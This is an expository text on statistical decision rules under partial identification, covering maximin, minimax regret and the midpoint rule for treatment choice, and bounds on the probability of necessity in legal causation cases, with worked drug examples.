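People's answers may change once they know how a doctor will use them. A man who reads that the drug saves those who want it might start to want it, although he would have avoided it before. Stensrud and colleagues expect doctors' intentions to stay the same if a study confirms their usual decisions, but perhaps not if it shows that they should do the opposite. They suggest asking doctors what they would have intended to do if they had not seen the results. They point out that the best rule based on measured characteristics alone does not depend on how people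 choose, so it is less vulnerable to this problem.

Treatment over months or years raises another difficulty. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, argue that people have little reason to think about or report their preferences when an algorithm makes the decisions. Their answers may become even less reliable after the algorithm has overruled them several times. They propose letting people make their own decisions at first, then switching to the algorithm when that becomes better for the patient. The only choices the algorithm uses are the real ones people made before the switch. If the necessary quantities are known, the best rule of this kind does at least as well on average as leaving people to decide throughout or using the standard algorithm from the start.

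Laurendeau and colleagues use the example of a trial of 630 patients with chronic back pain, who were randomised to one treatment at the start and another three months later. The trial didn't record which treatments the doctors would have recommended, so the researchers consider adding hypothetical observational data on 1,000 patients from the same population. This again requires assuming that both sources describe the same people.

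## Decision rules for when the interval leaves the choice open

Even after a doctor has used every survey, covariate and stated preference available, the best decision may still change somewhere inside the interval. For Dawid and Senn's drug this happens at a harm weight of 4. The value of treating people, compared with not treating them, is then

benefit − 4 × harm = 0.28 − 3 × harm

The net benefit of treatment is 0.28 per person if the drug harms no one and −0.08 if it harms 12% of people, the highest rate consistent with the trial and the survey. The unit is one person helped, so at the lower end treating a hundred people would be as bad as failing to help eight. Treatment is worthwhile if the drug harms fewer than 9.3% of people, but more data of the same kind would not show whether it does. A doctor with well-founded beliefs about how common harm is can average over them. The rules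 below use only the two ends of the interval.

### Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible result is best. Not treating is worth 0 and treating could be worth as little as −0.08, so a doctor who follows maximin does not treat. The upper bound of 0.28 does not affect the choice.

An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option, and the minimax-regret rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the drug harms no one, not treating loses 0.28 compared with treating. If the drug harms 12% of people, treating loses 0.08 compared with not treating. The largest regret is 0.08 for treating and 0.28 for not treating, so the doctor treats. Manski recommends this criterion because a decision with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is.

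The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results, where the weight on the best result, a, expresses the decision-maker's optimism. The score for treating is 0.28a − 0.08(1 − a), which is positive when a is above 22%. Setting a to zero gives maximin, and setting it to 50% gives the midpoint, 0.10.

| Harm weight | Value of treating | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz: treat if the weight on the best result is above |
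|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 to 0.28 | treat | treat | treat at any weight |
| 4 | −0.08 to 0.28 | do not treat | treat | 22% |
| 5 | −0.20 to 0.28 | do not treat | treat | 42% |
| 6 | −0.32 to 0.28 | do not treat | do not treat | 53% |

Maximin's choice also depends on how the doctor writes down the payoffs. The table counts +1 for each person the drug helps, −4 for each person it harms, and nothing for people left untreated. The doctor could instead count +1 for each person helped by treating and +4 for each person spared harm by not treating. The difference between the options is still benefit − 4 × harm. But treating is now worth between 0.28 and 0.40 and not treating between 0 and 0.48, so maximin favours treating because its worst case is better. Hurwicz's rule now favours treating when the weight on the best result is below 78%. The two ways of counting always agree only at a weight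 of 50%.

Minimax regret avoids this problem because regret depends only on the difference between the options. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise compare policies with each other, so they can leave the value of not treating each response type unspecified.

### Two options: the higher midpoint has the smaller maximum regret

Minimax regret and the midpoint rule agree at every harm weight in the table, and they always agree when there are two options and everyone must get the same one. Suppose the value of treating minus the value of not treating lies between L, which is negative, and U, which is positive. Treating has its largest regret when the difference is L, and that regret is −L. Not treating has its largest regret when the difference is U, and that regret is U. Treating therefore has the smaller maximum regret when

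−L < U, which is the same as (L + U) / 2 > 0

The left side of the second inequality is the midpoint.

The same holds for a clinic that can treat only one of two groups, provided that the truth about one group doesn't constrain the truth about the other. Let the benefit lie between L₁ and U₁ in group 1 and between L₂ and U₂ in group 2. If the clinic treats group 1, regret is largest when the benefit is L₁ in group 1 and U₂ in group 2, so the maximum regret is U₂ − L₁. If it treats group 2, the maximum regret is U₁ − L₂. Treating group 1 has the smaller maximum regret when U₂ − L₁ < U₁ − L₂, which is equivalent to L₂ + U₂ < L₁ + U₁, so the clinic should treat group 1 when that group has the higher midpoint.

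For a choice between two options, the midpoint rule can be justified even if the truth isn't near the midpoint, because it compares the sizes of the two possible mistakes. In the version of Li and Pearl's phone company where driving a customer away costs $100, the offer to group 1 is worth between −$5.14 and $9.94 per customer. Making the offer risks losing $5.14 and withholding it risks forgoing $9.94, so the company makes the offer under minimax regret, as it does under the midpoint rule. Minimax regret limits how much a wrong decision can cost but doesn't prevent one, and in the population that Li and Pearl simulated, the offer would lose money.

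The proof works only on a scale where gains and losses add up, such as money or the number of people helped. It does not justify using the midpoint of an interval for the number of patients to treat.

### Three options: the agreement breaks

Suppose a clinic has enough doses for one of three groups, with these intervals for the probability of benefit:

| Group | Probability of benefit | Midpoint | Maximum regret |
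|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 − 0 = 0.90 |

A group's maximum regret is the highest upper end among the other groups' intervals minus the lower end of its own. Ranking by midpoints puts group 1 first, but group 2 has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the minimax regret choice. Choosing group 1 could mean helping 10% of people when another group would have helped 90%, a loss of 80 percentage points. Choosing group 2 could lose at most 50 points.

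Without group 3, the maximum regret is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 for group 1 and 0.50 for group 2, so the clinic would choose group 1. Adding group 3, which the clinic would never choose, makes it prefer group 2 to group 1. This kind of reversal is a standard objection to minimax regret. One can reply that group 3 adds a real way for group 1 to be the wrong choice, but many people will still find the reversal hard to accept. Midpoints avoid it, since each group's midpoint depends only on its own interval. But with three options the midpoint rule is Hurwicz's rule with equal weights, and it no longer minimizes the maximum regret.

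When the options depend on the same unknowns, subtracting the ends of separate intervals overstates the regret. Manski gives a method for this case, applied to choosing a drug's dose from a trial that tested only a few doses. He assumes that higher doses never make the disease worse and never remove a side effect. For each pair of doses, a linear programme finds the largest possible advantage of one over the other. A dose's maximum regret is the largest advantage that any other dose could have over it. The best choice by this measure is sometimes a dose that the trial did not test.

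### Treating part of a group

A health authority that decides for many similar patients has an option that a doctor with one patient lacks, which is to treat some of them. If it treats a randomly chosen share s with the drug, at a harm weight of 4, its regret is 0.28 × (1 − s) if the drug harms no one and 0.08 × s if it harms 12%. Raising s lowers the first figure and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

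s = 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.08) = 78%

The maximum regret is then 0.062 per person, compared with 0.08 for treating everyone and 0.28 for treating no one. Manski proved the general formula, in which the treated share is the largest possible regret from treating no one, divided by the sum of that regret and the largest possible regret from treating everyone. The share falls gradually as the harm weight rises, from 58% at a weight of 5 to 47% at a weight of 6. An authority that had to treat everyone or no one would instead switch from everyone to no one at a weight of 5.67, where the midpoint crosses zero.

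The share to treat also depends on how the authority values differences between good and bad results. Suppose treating no one has a value of 0.21, the recovery rate without the drug, so that treating everyone has a value between 0.13 and 0.49. If the authority cares about proportional changes and so maximises the logarithm of this value, Manski's formula gives a share of 60% instead of 78%. The worst result counts for more because a fall from 0.21 to 0.13 is a large proportional loss.

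Manski argues for splitting patients between treatments for the same reason that investors hold several assets. Splitting guarantees that some patients get the worse treatment, but it avoids the risk that everyone does. Nobody minds when investors do this, but Manski reports that people object when a planner does it to patients. They argue that equals deserve equal treatment, and here 22% of patients would go without a drug that other patients just like them receive. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of getting the drug beforehand, but concedes that the principle fails once people receive different treatments. He regards equal treatment as an ethical consideration separate from consequences, and a calculation of total welfare doesn't include it.

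Manski also argues for splitting because it amounts to a randomized experiment. An authority that treats new patients every year could compare outcomes and adjust the share it treats. This works when the unknown is an average outcome, but it fails for Dawid and Senn's drug. The trial has already measured both recovery rates. The unknown is how many people the drug harms, and comparing treated with untreated patients doesn't reveal that. After ten years of splitting, the interval would still run from −0.08 to 0.28, and the authority would still treat 78%.

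### The midpoint as an estimate

A regulator sometimes needs to publish one figure for the probability of benefit that isn't tied to a treatment decision. An estimate e of a quantity between L and U can be too high by at most e − L and too low by at most U − e. Raising e increases the first error and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at the midpoint. For the drug, the midpoint can't be wrong by more than 0.06, and any other estimate could be. Minimizing the largest squared error also gives the midpoint, because a larger error has a larger square.

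If the ends of the interval are known, the best estimate is the middle, and its worst possible error is half the interval's width. Song (2013), in *Point Decisions for Interval-Identified Parameters*, proves a large-sample version for the case where the ends must be estimated. Song judges a method by how much its worst error could exceed that half-width. An estimate that puts more than half its weight on one end can do arbitrarily badly, because the interval may be very long and the truth may be at the other end. The best method is to average the most precise available estimates of the two ends, with equal weights.

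Song shows that giving more weight to the end of the interval that is estimated more precisely makes the maximum regret unlimited. Statisticians weight estimates this way when they combine two estimates of the same number. With 1,000 people in each trial group and in the survey, this weighting would put the drug's probability of benefit at 0.356, because the survey estimates the upper end more precisely than the trial estimates the lower one. Recruiting more people to the survey alone would then push the estimate towards 0.40.

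When the interval comes from missing survey answers, Song's method amounts to filling in one half for each missing answer. In Stoye's survey about job loss, where filling in 0% gave 14.10% and filling in 100% gave 18.55%, the estimate would be 16.3%. Song's proof assumes that the ends of the interval vary smoothly with the underlying probabilities. For the probability of benefit, this assumption fails when two terms in the formula for an end are tied.

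The proof also assumes that overestimates and underestimates are equally costly. Suppose instead that an overestimate costs o for each unit of error and an underestimate costs u. The worst costs are o × (e − L) and u × (U − e), and they are equal when

e = (o × L + u × U) / (o + u)

A safety regulator might consider understating harm three times as bad as overstating it. The drug harms between 0 and 12% of people, so the regulator should then report 9% instead of the midpoint, 6%. The matching estimate of benefit is 37%. If the loss grows with the square of the error, √o and √u replace o and u in the formula, and the estimate of harm becomes 7.6%.

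An estimate chosen this way shouldn't be used in a treatment decision that already has a harm weight, because the seriousness of harm would then be counted twice, once in the weight and once in the estimate. At a weight of 5, for example, the regulator's 9% gives a score of 0.28 − 4 × 0.09 = −0.08, which counts against the drug, although the drug is the minimax-regret choice.

### When the data also contain sampling error

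The decision rules so far assume that the ends of the interval are known. In *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, Qiu and Stoye (2026) describe a simple model, based on earlier work by Stoye, that adds sampling error. A study estimates an effect μ with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is σ. The effect that matters for the decision lies within a known distance k of μ. A larger study reduces σ but not k. A decision rule converts the estimate into a share of people to treat, and its regret is the average shortfall over repeated samples.

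If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25 standard errors, the rule with the smallest maximum regret is to treat everyone when the estimate is positive and no one when it is negative. The identification gap then makes no difference to the decision. If k is larger, the authority should treat no one when the estimate is below −k\*, everyone when it is above k\*, and a share of

(estimate + k\*) / (2k\*)

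in between. The cut-off k\* solves k\*/(2k) = 1/2 − Φ(−k\*/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function, as before. It is always smaller than k. It is close to k when k is several times σ, and it falls towards zero as k approaches the threshold of σ√(π/2).

The threshold arises because following the sign of the estimate can push the maximum regret above k/2. Suppose μ is zero. The true effect could be k or −k, the data look the same in both cases, and the authority treats half the time, so the regret is k/2 either way. Now let μ be slightly above zero while the true effect is at the bottom of its range. The possible loss falls slightly to k − μ, but the probability of treating rises to Φ(μ/σ). When σ is small, this probability rises steeply, and the regret climbs above k/2 if and only if k is greater than σ√(π/2). Changing the treated share gradually with the estimate brings the maximum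 regret back to k/2.

For Dawid and Senn's drug at a harm weight of 4, the midpoint of the value of treating is 0.10 and the interval extends 0.18 either side. Treating that 0.18 as known, although a real study would have to estimate it too, the model gives these results:

| People in each trial group and in the survey | Standard error of the midpoint | Identification gap in standard errors | Share treated if the estimate is 0.10 |
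|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.177 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 200 | 0.125 | 1.4 | 93% |
| 300 | 0.102 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 3.2 | 78% |

An authority should hedge more as its evidence improves. In a small study, chance strongly affects whether the estimate is positive, which already spreads the risk across the samples the authority might have drawn. In a large study, chance has little effect, so the authority has to randomise deliberately. By 1,000 people, sampling error hardly matters and the share matches Manski's 78%.

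Under a conventional significance test, the authority would instead keep its current practice and treat no one, because with 1,000 people the estimate of 0.10 is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, which is not significant at the two-sided 5% level. Manski objects that such tests hold the probability of one kind of error at a conventional level without considering how large the loss from each error would be. Regret is calculated by multiplying the probability of each error by the loss it would cause.

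### Too many acceptable rules

Statisticians usually begin by discarding any rule that another rule matches in every situation and beats in some. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that this step discards nothing when the sign of the effect is only partially identified. Wherever the true effect could be positive or negative, a rival can match a rule only by treating equally often. In their model, two rules that treat equally often in all those situations must be the same rule. So even the rule "treat only if the estimate is between 0.1 and 0.2" survives. When the effect is fully identified, any rule that is not a simple cut-off is beaten by one that is.

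Maximin selects the current practice whatever the data show. Sampling error means that a harmful true effect is always possible, and maximin protects only against that case.

Minimax regret has many solutions once the gap is large enough. One alternative to the gradual rule treats a share Φ(estimate / √(2k²/π − σ²)). With 1,000 people in the drug example, both rules treat about 78% when the estimate is 0.10. If the estimate were 0.20, the estimated interval would run from 0.02 to 0.38, entirely above zero, and the gradual rule would treat everyone while the alternative would leave 7% untreated. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the gradual rule because it randomises over the smallest range of estimates within a broad and natural class of solutions. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) penalises the square of regret instead. The best rules are then logistic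 curves, which always treat some people and leave some untreated.

Qiu and Stoye apply the gradual rule to the question of whether a Colombian college subsidy programme should raise the ability score it requires of students. The data identify the subsidy's effect only for students near the eligibility boundary, and k grows with the distance from it. Raising the requirement would lose an estimated $6,300 per affected student, with a standard error of about $1,100. For a rise of 8 points, k is at most $2,900 under the three assumptions they try, and the rule leaves the requirement unchanged. For a rise of 38 points, k could be as much as $12,200, and the rule would raise the requirement with probability 24%. Qiu and Stoye admit that their assumptions about how quickly the effect can change are ad hoc.

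These formulas assume normally distributed estimates with a known standard deviation. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, justify them as approximations for large samples of other kinds of data. In ordinary large-sample theory, sampling error vanishes while the identification gap stays, and many rules then look equally good. They instead let the gap shrink as the sample grows, so that neither problem becomes negligible relative to the other. Song also uses this device. If a dataset is so large that identification is the only problem, they recommend putting the estimated ends of the interval into the known-interval formula, as with the 78% above.

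*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) finds exact rules for a wider class of problems, but other problems have no known formula. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for approximate solutions. The algorithm starts with a set of candidate rules, finds the situation in which the current mixture of rules does worst, shifts weight towards the rules that do better there, and repeats. The maximum regret of the resulting mixture is within a chosen margin of the lowest that any mixture of those rules can achieve. With 1,000 candidate rules, losses between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.01, about 138,000 rounds are enough. On Stoye's model, the algorithm closely reproduces the exact solution.

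### Rules for many kinds of patient

A hospital usually wants a rule that depends on each patient's characteristics. One approach is to solve the minimax problem as if the population were known and then estimate the solution from data. Ben-Michael and colleagues do this for payoffs that depend on response types. Some payoffs don't need this method because, according to *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025), the data determine the average loss if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome, as in the search engine example. A loss with a harm weight other than 1 doesn't have this form.

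Ben-Michael and colleagues minimise the largest possible loss relative to a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. They consider treating no one, treating everyone, and an ideal policy that knows how many people of each kind the treatment would harm. Loss relative to the ideal policy is regret. For Dawid and Senn's drug, with no cost of treatment, these are the highest harm weights at which each benchmark still leads to treatment:

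| Benchmark | Trial alone | Trial and survey |
|---|---|---|
| Treating no one | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| The ideal policy | 3.67 | 5.67 |
| Treating everyone | no limit | no limit |

The possible harm dominates the decision when the doctor measures regret against treating no one. If she measures it against treating everyone, she can lose only by withholding a drug that helps on average, so she treats no matter how much weight she gives to harm. Measuring regret against the ideal policy gives an answer in between. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive a formula for this case, and when treatment has no cost, it amounts to applying the midpoint rule separately to each kind of patient. They consider only rules that treat all or none of the patients of a given kind, and note that randomising could reduce the maximum regret further.

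Ben-Michael and colleagues apply the method to right heart catheterization, a test in which doctors thread a tube into the artery leading to the lungs. The data cover 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the test. After adjusting for recorded characteristics, they estimate that it raised the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points (standard error 1.2). It may still help some patients, because it can lead to life-saving treatment.

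With a harm weight of 1, the best rule based on a single cut-off gives the procedure to patients without a do-not-resuscitate order whose predicted chance of surviving two months is below 50%. Raising the weight towards 2 lowers the cut-off, and if the benchmark is treating no one, eventually no patient gets the procedure. Reducing the weight to 0.5, with treating everyone as the benchmark, extends the procedure to almost everyone without an order and most people with one, including many whom it harms on average. Rules that treat almost no one could fail to help up to 25% of patients, and rules that treat almost everyone could harm up to 30%. Because doctors chose who had the procedure, these figures depend on the records capturing all the confounding.

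A hospital that finds it hard to settle on a harm weight could cap the share of people harmed instead. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) develops rules that keep this share below a chosen level, and *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) treats such a limit as a constraint under partial identification. A crude way to keep harm below 5% is to treat a random 5% of people, since treatment can't harm anyone who doesn't get it. The hospital can treat many more by using the bounds. Dawid and Senn's drug would harm at most 12% of people if everyone took it, so the hospital could treat a random 42% and keep harm to about 5%. If it knew which treatment each patient would choose, it could treat all the avoiders, of whom the drug harms at most 1 in 30, and a random 36% of the choosers. It would then treat 55% of all patients with the same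 limit on harm.

### When more data are worth buying

In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) treats data collection as part of the decision, with a cost and a budget. Opocher suggests thinking of maximum regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay if she had to compensate everyone for a wrong decision. The value of new data is then the amount by which it reduces that maximum payment.

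With the trial alone and a harm weight of 4, treating with Dawid and Senn's drug is worth between −0.35 and 0.28 per patient. An authority that must treat everyone or no one, and wants to minimize its maximum regret, would treat no one, with a maximum regret of 0.28. If it also had the survey, it would treat everyone, with a maximum regret of 0.08. For 10,000 patients, the survey reduces the largest possible loss from the equivalent of 2,800 people helped to 800. That reduction could justify the expense of a large survey.

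Enlarging the trial and survey would do much less. In Stoye's model, the maximum regret stops falling once the identification gap exceeds 1.25 standard errors, and stays at half the gap. For the drug with both sources, this happens with about 150 people in each trial group and in the survey. A larger study would estimate the interval more accurately but would not lower the maximum regret below 0.09.

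The value of a survey is harder to judge before it is run, because its results may not narrow the interval at all. In the earlier example, where half of people chose the drug, the survey left the trial's interval unchanged. Since such a result is always possible, the worst case with a survey is as bad as the worst case without one, and a strict minimax comparison would never justify paying for it. Justifying a survey therefore requires a judgment about how likely a useful result is. Li and Pearl's formulas for the average narrowing are one attempt at this, and Opocher's framework allows for a prior over the possible states of the world.

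Manski advises looking for better data rather than more of the same. In the invented example that divides patients by disease severity, the trial data alone show that at most 6% of all patients are harmed. At a harm weight of 4, treating everyone is worth between 0.10 and 0.28, and treatment does no net harm in either severity group even in the worst case. The maximum regret therefore falls to zero without a survey, provided the trial recorded how ill each patient was at the start.

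## Judging whether a treatment caused an outcome that has already happened

The decisions so far concern people whom a doctor has not yet treated, but a court may have to decide whether a drug caused an illness that a person developed after taking it. In most civil cases, the claimant wins if it is more likely than not that she would have stayed well without the drug.

The relevant probability is the probability of necessity, which is the share of people who took the drug and fell ill who would not have fallen ill without it. It excludes people who stayed well, so it can be high even for a very safe drug. If a drug gives one user in a million a disease that nobody gets otherwise, the probability of necessity for that user is 1.

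### Bounds from a trial

*Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2018) describes a hypothetical trial in which 30 of 100 people die with a drug and 12 of 100 die without it. Ann took the drug outside the trial and died. At most 12 of the 30 deaths would have happened anyway, so the drug caused at least 18 of them, or 60%. It may have caused all 30, if it would have saved all 12 people who would have died without it. The probability that the drug caused Ann's death, called the probability of necessity, is therefore between 0.60 and 1.

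Let p now be the risk of the illness if everyone takes the drug and q the risk if no one does. By the same argument that bounded the probability of benefit, the people who would fall ill only with the drug make up at least p − q of the population, and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. Dividing by p gives

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p)

where RR is the relative risk, p/q. The upper end is below 1 only if p and q add up to more than 1. For a rare illness, the bounds therefore run from 1 − 1/RR to 1 whenever the drug raises the risk.

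If the drug more than doubles the risk (a risk ratio, or RR, above 2), more than half of the cases among users are extra cases, so the lower bound on the probability that the drug caused a given user's case is above 50%. If RR is below 2, the lower bound is below 50%, but the upper bound is still 100%. Suppose 12 in 10,000 people fall ill with the drug and 10 in 10,000 without it, an RR of 1.2. The drug may have caused only two of the 12 cases (17%), or it may have caused all 12 while preventing the 10 that would have occurred without it. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) credits James Robins and Sander Greenland with warning that an RR below 2 doesn't show that the probability is below 50%.

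Courts haven't always followed the bounds. In a 1982 case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, after a swine flu vaccination, a federal court in California held that an RR above 2 was enough to meet the claimant's burden of proof, which agrees with the bounds. The ruling is quoted in *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law. Other courts have required a doubling of risk. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, cite a 2004 breast-implant case in California, and Schachtman Law cites a 2009 appeals ruling that Texas law requires doubling. In Britain, the Supreme Court discussed a doubling test without having to decide on it, and people still refer to the test, according to Laleng and Feeny (2021) in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*.

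Requiring a doubled risk can be defended as a rule about the burden of proof. The claimant has to show that the probability that the drug caused the outcome exceeds 50%, and an RR of 1.2 isn't enough to show that. It also isn't enough to show that the drug probably didn't cause the outcome. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, concludes that epidemiological evidence with an RR below 2 can't settle the question alone but may help when combined with other evidence.

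### When 2 is the right dividing line

If the drug never prevents the illness, the probability of necessity is exactly 1 − 1/RR, and 2 is the correct dividing line. Without that assumption, even a drug that lowers the average risk may be the probable cause of a particular illness. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, half of people have some trait:

| | Ill if treated | Ill if untreated | Probability of necessity |
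|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 40% | 10% | 0.75 to 1 |
| Without the trait | 10% | 80% | 0 to 1 |
| Trait not known for the claimant | 25% | 45% | 0.60 to 1 |

Treatment nearly halves the overall risk. But of every 50 treated people who fall ill, 40 have the trait, and at least 30 of those 40 would have stayed well without treatment. A claimant would win if nobody had recorded whether she had the trait. If the court learned that she lacked it, the statistics would no longer decide the case.

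Tian and Pearl discuss an objection by David Freedman and Philip Stark, who argue that a court should consider only people who share the claimant's characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that if every relevant detail were included, the probability of causation would always be zero or one. They take "more probable than not" to mean that a court should define the comparison group by the most specific features for which reliable data exist.

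*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that courts also count an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and that person's twin dies later but before the study ends. The other pair survives. Half of each group has died by the end, so RR is 1 and 1 − 1/RR is 0, although the exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group. By the courts' definition, then, 1 − 1/RR can be too low even if the exposure never protects anyone.

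### What the midpoint would do in court

For a rare illness and a drug that raises the risk, the midpoint of the interval is 1 − 1/(2RR), which is above 50% whenever RR is above 1:

| Relative risk | Probability of necessity | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.02 | 0.02 to 1 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 to 1 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.75 |
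| 5 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.90 |

A court that used the midpoint would rule in favor of any claimant whose drug raised the risk at all. Many makers of harmless drugs would also lose, because about half of studies of a harmless drug show a relative risk slightly above 1 by chance.

At any RR above 1, the midpoint is correct only if the drug also prevents exactly half of the cases that would occur without it. With 12 cases per 10,000 users and 10 per 10,000 non-users, the midpoint attributes seven of the 12 cases to the drug. The other five would have happened anyway, so the drug must prevent the remaining five of the 10 cases expected without it. Few drugs that cause an illness are likely to be that good at preventing it. If this one prevents none, it harmed only two of the 12 claimants, but a court using the midpoint would compensate all of them.

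In civil law the claimant has to prove her case, and when the interval extends on both sides of 50%, the statistics haven't proved it. A judge who replaced the interval with its midpoint would in effect shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. Minimax regret would agree with the midpoint rule, as it does for other choices between two options, if the court regarded mistakes in either direction as equally bad, but civil law doesn't treat the two verdicts alike.

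### From the trial to one claimant

Dawid, Musio and Fienberg set out the conditions for applying a trial's relative risk to Ann. The treated and untreated trial participants who share Ann's known characteristics must be comparable with each other, and Ann must be comparable with them. The court must also know enough about Ann that it would learn nothing more about her health from her decision to take the drug. If she took it because she felt very unwell, and the court doesn't know this, she may have been more likely to die than the trial participants even without the drug.

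Real evidence rarely meets these conditions. Dawid and colleagues discuss benfluorex, a diabetes drug sold in France as Mediator and linked to heart valve disease. A study of more than a million diabetic patients found a relative risk of 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 4.0. Taken at face value, this means the probability of necessity for a patient with valve disease is at least 0.68, or at least 0.58 at the lower confidence limit. But the study was observational and its adjustments were fairly crude, so some of the excess risk may reflect differences between the patients who took the drug and those who didn't.

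### Adding data on people who chose for themselves

Tian and Pearl don't assume that a person's choice is uninformative. They combine a trial with observational data on people who decided for themselves, as the claimant did. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of people who took the drug and died, took it and survived, avoided it and died, and avoided it and survived. As in the earlier subtraction, choosers who would die without the drug make up q − c of everyone. Subtracting them from the a choosers who died leaves the deaths that the drug must have caused:

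max(0, (a + c − q)/a) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (a + b + c − q)/a)

The formula uses only the untreated group from the trial, because the observational data already show how people who choose the drug do when they take it.

Here are three possible surveys to go with the trial in which 30% died with the drug and 12% without it. Each has 100 users and 100 non-users, and in each 18 of the users died. Dawid, Murtas and Musio use the first, and the other two are variations on it.

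| Non-users who died | Users who would have died without the drug | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1 |
| 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.78 to 1 |
| 10 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 0.22 to 1 |

The trial alone gave a lower end of 0.60. The first two surveys strengthen Ann's case, and the third weakens it, because it shows that people who chose the drug were sicker to begin with. The midpoint in the last row is 0.61, so Ann would still win under the midpoint rule.

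### The drug lawsuit

Tian and Pearl's own example is a lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who took a drug to relieve a symptom. The manufacturer points to a trial in which the drug barely raised the death rate. The plaintiff replies that the trial covers all patients, whereas Mr. A chose the drug himself and died while using it. The figures are invented, and the counts are in thousands:

| | Trial, with drug | Trial, without drug | Chose the drug | Avoided the drug |
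|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

The relative risk in the trial is 1.14, which alone would put the probability of necessity between 0.125 and 1. Combining the trial with the observational data supports the plaintiff's case, even though only 0.2% of users in the observational data died, compared with 2.8% of non-users. The trial implies that 1.4% of all patients would die if no one took the drug. In the observational data, patients who avoided the drug and died also make up 1.4% of everyone (28 of 2,000). So none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, which means it killed every user who died, including Mr. A. The formula gives (0.001 + 0.014 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1.

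Tian and Pearl explain the pattern by supposing that terminally ill patients avoid the drug. The drug kills only two in 1,000 of the people who choose it, but the probability of necessity is 1 because none of them died from any other cause.

The conclusion requires consistency and a shared population, the usual assumptions for combining a trial with a survey. Mr. A must also belong to that population and have made his choice in the same way as the others. The manufacturer in the example wants the court to dismiss the observational data as biased. A difference in population would be a valid objection, but confounding is not, because the method relies on it.

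The result is also sensitive to small changes in the figures. If 1.5% of untreated trial patients had died instead of 1.4%, the lower end would fall from 1 to 0. If 1.3% had died, no population could have produced both sets of data. With a million people in each column, the 95% margin of error for the lower end is about 0.28, so the probability would still clearly exceed 50%. With 1,000 in each column, one more death in the trial's untreated group would reduce the lower end to 0.

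### Evidence on an intermediate step

Researchers sometimes know how a drug causes harm. Suppose Ann's drug can kill only by causing a complication, which occurs in 25% of people with the drug and 2.5% without it. About 90% of people with the complication die, compared with 10% of those without it. Dawid, Murtas and Musio chose these figures to match the trial's death rates of 30% and 12%. If nothing confounds either step, knowing the mechanism limits the number of deaths the drug can have caused, as it limited the benefit in the inflammation example.

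Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, add evidence about the claimant herself. They prove that the probability that the drug caused the death is then the product of the probabilities for each observed step. Applied to Ann, the rule gives the last two rows here:

| Evidence on the complication | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 to 1 |
| Rates known from the trial, Ann's case unknown | 0.60 to 0.76 |
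| Ann had the complication | 0.80 to 1 |
| Ann did not have it | 0 to 0.03 |

Evidence that a step in the process by which a drug works didn't happen can show that the drug certainly or almost certainly did not cause the outcome, but evidence that the step did happen usually does less to support a claim that the drug was the cause. Suppose a drug raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds, so the probability that it made a healthy child who took it well is at least 0.50. If the drug works through a long chain of equally strong steps, and researchers confirm that every step happened in the child, the lower bound rises only to 0.58.

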